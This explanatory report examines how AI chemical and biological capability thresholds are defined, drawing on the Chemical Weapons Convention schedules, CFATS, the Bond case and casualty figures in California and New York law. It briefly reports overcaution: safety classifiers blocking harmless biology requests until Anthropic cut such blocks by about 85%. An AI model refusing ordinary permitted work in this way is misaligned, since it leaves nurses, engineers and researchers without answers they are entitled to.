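# Defining Dangerous Chemical and Biological Knowledge for AI: Capability Thresholds and the Problem of Ordinary Industrial Chemicals

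## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and why ordinary chemicals strain it

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or lawmaker has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. AI companies set thresholds for several dangers, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons address the worry that a model might guide a person with little training through work that once took specialists, and that many people could die as a result. Companies and laws often place these weapons in the wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

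Chlorine shows why the chemical part of a capability threshold is hard to write. Water utilities disinfect drinking water with it, plastics makers need it for PVC, and the chemical industry produces tens of millions of tonnes a year. It is also a poison gas. The German army released it at Ypres in 1915, and a century later inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that attackers had used it in Syria. A developer who lets a model discuss chlorine freely leaves a gap in its safeguards against chemical weapons, but blocking the subject would deprive water engineers and poison-control nurses of a source of ordinary information.

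Chlorine is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. It is one of many toxic industrial chemicals, which are poisonous substances that companies make and ship in large quantities for ordinary purposes such as treating water or making plastics.

Toxicity alone does not show which chemicals should cause concern. Dan Kaszeta, writing on AI and CBRN defence in European Security & Defence in 2024, pointed out that nearly every plausible compound, including water, is poisonous at some concentration. Some nerve agents, such as his examples of pyridostigmine and physostigmine, are also medicines, depending on the dose. He added that an industrial accident and a terrorist attack with the same chemical differ in intent and mechanism but cause the same harm. A person drafting a rule therefore cannot use a physical property to separate the weapon from the product.

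### Hazard and uplift

One option is a hazard-based rule, which applies according to how dangerous a substance or fact is in itself. Much of chemical safety law works this way, and works well, because the usual result is a warning label or a handling requirement and the product still reaches its buyer. A hazard-based rule for an AI model usually results in a refusal, so the person who asked gets no answer. Applied strictly, such a rule would cover a lifeguard's question about fumes from pool chemicals.

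A developer can shrink the problem by restricting only a short list of substances with few peaceful uses. Chlorine then drops out of the rule altogether, despite its history. (The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, gets around this by adding a test of purpose to its lists.)

The other way is to measure uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it. The baseline is the tools and information the person is assumed to have already. By this measure, a model that explains why chlorine is poisonous adds almost nothing, since any encyclopedia does the same, but a model that could coach a beginner through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn would add a great deal. Kaszeta was sceptical about uplift in early 2024, arguing that AI would point a user towards some poisons, "but so will a library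 card".

That comparison is now dated. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, agrees that much of the relevant information is already on the internet. But it also reports that models help novices find that information and put it in context faster than searching does, and can supply some of the practical know-how that people otherwise learn only in the laboratory. The public availability of information is therefore a good argument for letting a model state a single fact, but a weaker one for letting it tutor someone at length.

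An uplift-based rule is also much harder to apply than reading a hazard label. Uplift is the difference between two situations, one with the model and one without, and somebody has to measure or estimate both. Differences between company policies add to the difficulty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how the leading developers word their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm would follow, so the same model could cross OpenAI's line and stay under Google DeepMind's.

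Uplift is a judgement about a whole model that determines whether it needs safeguards, but the safeguards then have to handle one question at a time. Developers commonly use a classifier, a separate program that scans a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as prohibited. A classifier cannot test how much a given answer would add to a given person's abilities. It works only from the text, which is mostly about substances and their effects. A policy based on uplift can therefore become, in daily use, close to a rule about hazard.

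### The parts of a threshold

Whoever writes a threshold has to fix six things, even if the final wording passes over some of them.

| Part | What it settles | How ordinary industrial chemicals strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | Which chemicals and organisms are in scope | A short list omits chlorine, while a toxicity test takes in most of chemistry. |
| Size of harm | How many casualties or how much damage count as catastrophic | The same chemical can cause a minor accident or a disaster, so its name is a poor guide to scale. |
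| User | Whose abilities the model has to raise: a novice's, a graduate's, an expert's | Many people with modest training already handle these chemicals at work, and "novice" describes them badly. |
| Baseline | What that user has without the model | Manuals and safety sheets cover these chemicals thoroughly, so uplift can be near zero while the hazard stays high. |
| Evidence | Which tests or judgements show that a model has reached the level | A correct answer about an industrial chemical may show only that the model knows chemistry. |
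| Consequence | What the developer must do next | Restrictions fall mainly on people with ordinary reasons to ask. |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarised CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. This summary is clear enough about the user but less clear about the substances. A "known weapon" could be a nerve agent that no factory sells or a gas that many factories sell, and "synthesise" suits only the nerve agent. The summary also gives no casualty figure and no baseline.

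The choices also affect one another. If a developer takes the broad reading and counts chlorine as a known weapon, the baseline includes a century of industry documentation, so a test of uplift will probably find little. The narrow reading makes the test cleaner but leaves out the chemicals that people meet most often. Neither reading is wrong on its face, but they put different models over the threshold and leave different questions unanswered.

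Evidence about what models can do is especially weak for chemicals. Bengio and colleagues explain that national security laws and weapons treaties make direct experiments legally risky, so researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless substitute tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals. Developers have also put less effort into chemical evaluations than biological ones, and they publish results in uneven detail or withhold them as too sensitive. Researchers also disagree about which users matter most, with some expecting models mainly to make existing experts more efficient and others expecting them to bring in beginners. This question is especially awkward for industrial chemicals, because many of the workers who handle them are already experts.

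### From the first policies to the laws

In 2023, the research organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a company's written plan for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Companies began publishing these plans in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and later described it as a guide written well before its models came near the capability levels in it.

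Between those two dates, the US government wrote its own threshold. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, defined a class of powerful "dual-use foundation models" by the serious risks they could pose. Its first example was a model capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Of the six parts, the order specified non-experts as the user and implied a baseline, since a barrier can only be lower than it was before. It did not list substances, set a number of casualties or define "substantially". Because it covered acquiring and using weapons as well as synthesising them, its wording included industrial chemicals, at least in principle.

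The order also required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. Until officials could settle on better criteria, this requirement depended on the computing power used in training, which is far easier to measure, with a general cut-off of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the idea of a lowered barrier for non-experts remained in company policies.

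Sixteen companies signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR counts four more since. Anterola and colleagues quote the (signatories') promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. Each company decides where to set its own thresholds.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. According to METR's comparison, nine of the twelve policies mention chemical weapons, usually as part of the abbreviation CBRN or paired with biological weapons. The policies of the coding company Magic and the Emirati technology group G42 cover only biological weapons, and the Canadian developer Cohere's policy covers neither. METR lists help with biological weapons among the most common threats across the policies but has no matching entry for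 chemical weapons. Most developers seem to have had pathogens mainly in mind and included chemicals as an addition.

Lawmakers then began to make parts of this compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws put figures on catastrophe, and one measure is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. In the European Union, a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

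The laws mostly don't set the threshold itself. A developer in California must have one and explain it, but can choose the wording and the tests. Anterola and colleagues regard this as the main defect of the current system. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare thresholds between companies. A company with a lax threshold can then claim to meet much the same commitments as a strict competitor, which puts pressure on the competitor to loosen its own. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold from expected harm. They could sketch one for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties, but found the public evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. They did not attempt one for chemical weapons, which would probably be harder still because there are fewer evaluations to draw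 on.

### Where the leading models stand

For the first year or two, these thresholds were plans for models that did not exist yet, but in 2025 companies began to act on them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and run code, as "High" in the biological and chemical domain and switched on the safeguards that go with that rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Bengio and colleagues describe similar decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind added mitigations to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the first model to trigger its early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

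All three decisions were precautionary. By 2026 the language was firmer. Anthropic stated that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, and it put Claude Opus 5, a model no more capable overall than Anthropic's best general release, in the same class. OpenAI rates both versions of GPT-6.2, released in November, High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

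Now that models have passed the lower threshold, developers and their critics argue mostly about the higher one. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In August it revised its threshold for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). It judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, again with some uncertainty. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the November model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2, but complained that readers could not tell what score would have counted as crossing it.

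Ordinary chemicals hardly figure in that argument, which concerns novel weapons and rare expertise. They matter at the lower threshold, where safeguards are already in use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic releases one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security research can apply for access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic's own judgement about the threshold therefore helps decide which version a scientist can use.

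Anthropic can also change which requests it blocks without changing the capability threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because they were catching too many harmless requests. Dual-use work remained off limits in virology and in toxicology, the study of how poisons such as chlorine harm the body.

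## Which substances count: lists, quantities and purpose

An AI developer that puts toxicology off limits still has to decide which poisons it is worried about. Lawmakers have spent decades deciding which chemicals to regulate, usually by naming the substances, setting a quantity at which the rules begin, or asking what the owner intends to do with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, does all three, so it is the obvious place for an AI company to look for a definition to borrow.

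### Lists

An annex to the Convention contains three lists, called schedules, and a chemical on any of them is a scheduled chemical. The schedules determine what governments declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that runs the treaty, and what its inspectors check. Members who want to add a chemical must weigh its danger against its ordinary usefulness, using the criteria in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

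| Schedule | Grounds for listing a chemical | Peaceful use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has a history as a chemical weapon, or poses a high risk because of its toxicity, its close resemblance to a listed agent or its role in the last stage of making one | Little or none | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin |
| 2 | It poses a significant risk because of its toxicity or its importance in making other listed chemicals | Some, but industry does not make it in large commercial quantities | Mainly precursors, the ingredients of other chemicals |
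| 3 | It has a history as a chemical weapon, or poses a risk because of its toxicity or its importance in making other listed chemicals | Industry may make it in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

A chemical's schedule number is a poor guide to how poisonous it is. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers need it in bulk and strict controls would disrupt them. The treaty allows only small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, under close supervision.

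Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written during the 2018 investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, gives two reasons. The negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s did not believe anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and the world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any inspection scheme to track.

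Countries may hold small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, and a chemical on no schedule can still be an illegal weapon. The annex includes the warning that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Newspapers tend to describe Schedule 1 incorrectly as a list of banned substances, as in TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the schedules over the treaty's broader definition, and this has influenced its position on chlorine.

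The Novichok nerve agents show how slowly a list can change. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, before the treaty existed, but they were still not on the schedules in 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding them. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia objected at first but changed its position after other members accepted some of the additions it had proposed. Members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, their first change to the annex.

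OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that such a change binds every member 180 days after formal notice, without national ratification. Although this is quick for a treaty, more than two years passed between the Salisbury attack and 7 June 2020, when the new entries took effect.

Less than eleven weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. At Germany's request, the OPCW (2020) had laboratories analyse his blood and urine. They found traces of a nerve agent that resembled two of the new entries in structure but was not on any schedule. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) counts four Novichok entries in the amendment. These entries cover the compound used against Skripal but not the closely related one used against Navalny.

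Both poisonings were illegal regardless. Chemistry World pointed out that the Salisbury attack had already broken the treaty, as had the use of chlorine in Syria, because the treaty forbids using any chemical as a weapon. The new entries gave the OPCW the right to monitor who holds these agents and who acquires their ingredients.

One remedy is to list families of related compounds instead of single ones. The annex already does this in places; in 2000 it listed 29 individual chemicals and 14 families. An article co-written by Greg Koblentz, as summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, recommends adding more Novichok families, including the one the Navalny agent appears to belong to, and controlling precursors by family as well. A wider family closes more gaps but probably also covers more compounds that nobody has studied and some that have a peaceful use.

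Software can now propose new compounds much faster than a committee can consider them. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery program had generated about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents and many compounds that appear on no list. The team made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the program predicted. But treaty members took about twenty months after the Salisbury poisoning to agree on a handful of additions, and could not have assessed thousands of candidates one at a time.

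The treaty's scientific advisers did not expect the lists to be complete. *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, a 2006 paper by Pearson, quotes a 2003 report by the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Wherever members draw the line, the board said, "there will always be unscheduled chemicals" that would pose a risk if misused. The board accepted some of that risk to keep inspections affordable and acceptable to governments.

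To avoid the problem by listing everything above some level of toxicity, a regulator would need toxicity data. Pearson cites a 1998 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency of nearly 3,000 chemicals that the United States made or imported in the largest volumes. For 43% of them, no basic toxicity information was publicly available, and only 7% had a full set. Europe had similar gaps. Its inventory held about 100,000 substances that had been on the market before 1981. Between 1993 and 2006, officials chose 141 high-volume chemicals for risk assessment and finished assessing 27. For many years, regulators would have lacked the data to judge most substances for such a list, though European law has since required manufacturers to supply much more of it.

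### Quantities

Rules about quantity suit bulk chemicals better. They leave the chemical legal and place duties on whoever holds or makes a lot of it. Under the Convention, for example, a plant that makes unscheduled organic chemicals comes under the inspection system if each year it makes more than 200 tonnes of them, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. This rule doesn't cover chlorine either, because chlorine is an element and organic chemicals are compounds of carbon.

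The United States went further in its domestic law. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security established the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*, the rules covered about 300 "chemicals of interest", including chlorine. A site that held more than a set quantity of any of these chemicals had to report it. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided whether the site was high-risk.

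According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, CISA based that decision mainly on the quantities and concentrations of dangerous chemicals on the site. In 2023 the United States had about 45,000 facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and CISA had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards, write a security plan and admit inspectors, who were supposed to come every two years.

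This was a sensible way to regulate chlorine. The treaty's schedules either include a chemical or leave it out, but a quantity rule can cover a large chemical plant and exempt a shop that sells pool supplies. The other 93% of facilities kept handling hazardous chemicals without the extra duties.

However, an official can use a quantity only to estimate how bad a release might be, not to tell whether anyone intends one. The sites with the most chlorine mostly have the best reasons to hold it. CFATS therefore also required high-risk sites to screen staff, and visitors with unescorted access to sensitive areas, for links to terrorism. CISA compared names with the government's watchlist, and by July 2023 it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people.

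Congress let the legal authority for CFATS expire on 28 July 2023, and three years later GAO described the programme as discontinued. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* tells companies that the agency can no longer make them report their chemicals or carry out their security plans. CISA still offers advice through a voluntary scheme called ChemLock, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet personnel voluntarily, but CISA did not agree.

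CISA officials also told GAO that they no longer have a way to collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. The amounts of chlorine in American plants did not change when the law lapsed, but no agency now counts them for this purpose. A quantity rule only works if someone does the counting, which matters a good deal when the rule is about an AI model.

### Purpose

The general purpose criterion is the part of the treaty that covers chlorine. Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, defines as a chemical weapon any toxic chemical or precursor "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The treaty then lists the permitted purposes:

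- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The treaty's default is prohibition, as The Trench points out, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has one of these purposes. Chlorine at a waterworks is exempt because treating water is a peaceful purpose, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone means to hurt people with it, and it doesn't have to be on a list first. Whether tear gas is legal depends on who uses it and where. Police may use it against rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

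OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes a "principle of consistency", under which a holder's stated purpose is not enough and the type and quantity of the chemical must also fit that purpose. A small laboratory that kept a factory-scale quantity of poison for research would have trouble meeting this requirement. Quantity serves here as evidence of intention, which works better for ordinary chemicals than a fixed cut-off.

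The criterion also applies to new compounds. Treaty members reviewed developments in science in 2003 and concluded that the definition already covered such compounds. A Novichok agent or a computer-generated molecule is illegal as a weapon even if it is not listed individually.

Enforcement is harder. The treaty leaves each government to ensure that people within its borders use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Pearson quotes the arms-control scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who observed in 2000 that the OPCW's staff were looking only at the chemicals on the schedules, so national authorities had the main responsibility for everything else. Pearson found that few people had worked out how national authorities should carry out this responsibility. He suggested that governments use their chemical safety programmes, which were already collecting data on what chemicals companies make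 and how those chemicals affect people. The data would help officials find dangerous chemicals, though officials would learn little from the data about what any particular owner intended.

Another weakness of the definition is that it sets no minimum amount of harm, as an American criminal case showed. Congress adopted almost the same wording in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which makes it a federal crime for anyone to possess or use a chemical weapon.

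Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over the following months, Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. She had stolen one from her employer and ordered the other, which photographers use for printing, from Amazon. Both can kill in high enough doses, but the prosecution did not dispute that she wanted only to cause a rash. The friend noticed the chemicals every time but once, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

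Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

The prosecutors had a strong case under the wording of the statute, because the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), a briefing for members of Congress, finds little doubt that a literal reading covered Bond's conduct. The appeals court upheld the conviction, although it called the law's breadth "striking" because it could cover the contents of every kitchen cupboard in the country.

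In June 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that no ordinary speaker of English would call Bond's conduct a chemical weapons attack. On the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime. He held that Congress would have had to state clearly that it wanted to take over local assault cases, which normally belong to the states, and it had not. The majority thought that whether something is a chemical weapon depends on both the chemical and the circumstances. Roberts allowed that the same two substances might qualify if someone used them against a whole city.

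Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the conviction could not stand, but he thought the definition was "utterly clear" and covered Bond. He objected that Congress had no constitutional power to punish her under it. He argued that the majority had made a merely broad law "broad and unintelligible", because anyone who handles a harmful chemical would now have to weigh all the circumstances to find out whether they were committing a felony.

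The Court did not interpret the treaty itself, and its reasoning depends on the division of power between the federal government and the states, which has no equivalent in an AI company's usage policy. But Roberts and Scalia's disagreement about drafting applies to such a policy too, because a definition based on purpose can be clear and cover trivial cases, or it can leave room for common sense and become hard to predict. For 16 years, prosecutors' good sense had made up for the breadth of the text. Roberts noted that the government had used the law in only a handful of cases, most of them involving terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances.

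### From chemicals to text

All of these rules were written for physical things that people make, store and ship. A language model receives and produces text, so each kind of rule is less useful when a developer applies it to that text.

Lists are the easiest to apply to AI, because software can search for names. But a chemical is on Schedule 1 partly because it has little or no peaceful use, whereas information about it does have peaceful uses. Doctors need to recognise sarin poisoning, and weapons inspectors and historians also have reasons to read about sarin. The treaty itself permits work on protection against chemical weapons. A classifier that blocked every mention of ricin would block questions from a nurse whose patient had swallowed castor beans. Searching only for Schedule 1 names would also miss chlorine, and a molecule that a program has just generated may have no name to search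 for.

Anthropic's thresholds raise a similar difficulty. They separate known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2), a division that resembles the one between scheduled and unscheduled chemicals but does not match it. Chlorine is unscheduled but has been a known weapon since 1915. The agent that poisoned Navalny was also unscheduled, but it was closely related to compounds that treaty members had listed the year before, so a reasonable person could call it either known or novel.

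Of the three criteria, quantity is the hardest to apply to AI. Unlike chlorine, text has no tonnage, and a reader can copy it any number of times. A developer could measure the length or detail of an answer instead, but one sentence can matter more than ten pages. A cut-off based on the amounts users mention would fall mainly on plant engineers, because most people who write about tonnes of chlorine work with it in those amounts. Some AI laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act, set cut-offs for training computation, but these apply to a model as a whole and cannot be used to separate one question from another.

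Purpose is the most important distinction, but it is seldom clear from a request to a model. Investigators in the Bond case had months of evidence. Postal inspectors had put cameras around the friend's house, which recorded Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and putting one of the chemicals in the friend's car. A model usually has a few lines from a stranger who has not yet done anything, and it has to respond in seconds. The user may explain why they are asking, but the model can rarely check the explanation.

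The developer then has to choose a default. If it follows the treaty and treats toxic chemistry as forbidden until someone shows a permitted purpose, almost nobody will get an answer, since hardly anyone can prove their purpose in a chat window. If it answers unless there are signs of bad intent, it depends on people revealing that intent. Chemical law can use the strict default because other institutions check the purposes people claim, but a question to a chatbot comes with no such checks. A factory manager who says that the chlorine is for water treatment has delivery records and a site that an inspector can visit and, until 2023 in the United States, also had staff whom the government had screened.

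A developer also has less discretion than the prosecutors who enforced the American statute. They could ignore cases about goldfish and thumb burns and reserve the law for serious plots, which kept it tolerable. A classifier applies its rule to every message it reads, so if the rule is as broad as the statute was, it will catch harmless messages from ordinary users every day.

### What can carry over

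Developers can still borrow from the treaty, most simply by using lists as it does, to decide what deserves a closer look. Under the treaty, a chemical's place on a schedule triggers declarations and inspections but doesn't determine whether it is a weapon. A developer could likewise have any mention of a Schedule 1 agent trigger a more careful check of the conversation, perhaps by a person, without treating the mention as grounds for refusal. The nurse would still get an answer. Mentioning chlorine would not trigger a check, so the developer would need another way to notice a worrying conversation about it.

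The principle of consistency also has a fairly close counterpart for AI models. Inspectors check whether the type and amount of a chemical fit the purpose its owner has declared, and a model can check whether the subject and detail of a request fit the purpose the user has stated. Someone who runs a water plant has obvious reasons to ask about storage rules, leak alarms and first aid. If their questions move on to things a water plant doesn't do, the stated purpose becomes less believable. A model can make this comparison without knowing who the user is, but the result is only as reliable as the model's knowledge of what people in a given job normally need, and a user can invent a purpose that fits the request.

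Checking the customer would give a stated purpose more weight. Under the treaty, for example, a member country that exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the treaty must obtain a certificate that states the end use and names the end user. AI companies can ask for similar information before they open a less restricted model to an organisation, and Anthropic already takes applications for Claude Mythos. A company that has identified a customer can withdraw access if the customer's requests stop matching the stated use.

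CFATS gives some idea of what this would take. According to GAO, CISA spent about $500,000 a year on personnel vetting, or roughly a dollar for each person under continuous checks when the programme ended. The cost was low partly because the government already had the watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security considers screening for terrorist links a job only government can do, because private companies can't access the databases. AI companies can confirm that a laboratory exists and that an applicant works there, but they also can't find out whether that person is on a watchlist.

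The number of users is another obstacle to verification. CISA officials worried that even a voluntary scheme for chemical plants might attract an unpredictable number of participants and would require the agency to protect their Social Security numbers and dates of birth. A public chatbot has many more users than the chemical industry has employees with access to dangerous sites. Verification can work for a laboratory or chemical company that needs detailed help over months, but a parent who has just mixed two cleaning products and wants to know whether to leave the room will not apply for access first.

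## How much harm counts: casualty numbers in laws and company policies

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no minimum amount of harm, which is how an injury as minor as a burned thumb could lead to a federal weapons case. People who write rules for AI have mostly tried to avoid that outcome by limiting the rules to catastrophes, so they have to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. American lawmakers have mostly settled on about 50 people dead or seriously injured. OpenAI's safety policy sets the figure in the thousands, and Anthropic's policy gives no general number.

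### What the laws count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The first critical harm it listed was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The bill did not say how many casualties that meant or define a chemical weapon, and it did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It set a threshold of $500 million in damage only for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes a model might commit with little human oversight. Developers would have had to decide for themselves how many casualties counted as "mass", and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they were wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

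California tried again a year later. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a chemical danger is a "catastrophic risk" if it meets four conditions:

- the risk is foreseeable and material;
- the model would play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage;
- all of that harm would come from a single incident;
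- the model's part in the incident would be "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical weapon.

The act defines neither "serious injury" nor "chemical weapon". The missing definition of a weapon matters less here than it did in the Bond case, because the casualty threshold excludes trivial cases such as a rash, which could not amount to 51 serious injuries. The missing definition of injury matters more, because a gas attack usually injures far more people than it kills, and the total depends on which injuries count as serious. A court might count anyone who spends a night in hospital, or it might require lasting damage.

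The number also measures only the size of the harm. The act does not specify how likely the harm must be, beyond the word "material", so two developers could agree that a model might help someone injure 60 people and still disagree about whether the law applies.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, but let the harm come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Prosecutors or regulators could therefore have added up the victims of a series of poisonings. The final version lowers the number but requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it covers smaller single attacks but not a series of small ones.

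Readers can easily miss that the test counts injuries as well as deaths. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis that legislators received before voting, summarises the test as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The same document gives the full definition, including injuries, a page later.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) made by replacing the original text. The new definition matches California's almost word for word. Like California's, it requires a single incident and does not define "weapon". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a law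 on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Losing control of a model counts as one if a single person is hurt. Because of the casualty number, however, a model helping someone hurt 40 people with a chemical weapon apparently does not count, since harm from a weapon qualifies only when a catastrophic risk has materialized.

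The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress to create federal oversight of advanced AI, uses the same number. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk involves "50+ deaths or serious injuries" or at least $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A model's help with a CBRN or cyber weapon counts only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Reporting would depend less on casualties than it does under state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, developers would have to report four kinds of events, and three of them, such as losing control of a model, require no harm.

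Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which now has two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by who tests a model and who can stop its release. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Such powers make a casualty figure less important, because an official can act on a judgement about a particular model without first showing that 51 people would be hurt.

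The European Union sets no casualty threshold. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk by broad effects, such as those on public health or safety, that can spread at scale. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists CBRN as one of the risks that developers must assess. Its description of that risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and "materials" as well as weapons, so it is the only one of these legal texts that clearly covers an industrial disaster. The AI Act does treat the death of one person as a serious incident, but that definition is for reporting events that have already happened.

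### What the companies count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind its "High" and "Critical" ratings, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its casualty threshold is at least 40 times the California law's, and its dollar threshold is more than 100 times as high. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

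OpenAI uses the figure to help decide which dangers to track. The figure is not part of the High threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold by giving a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. OpenAI describes the resulting danger as more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups, but does not say how large the attacks would be. Its example for the Critical level is a new pathogen that could kill millions.

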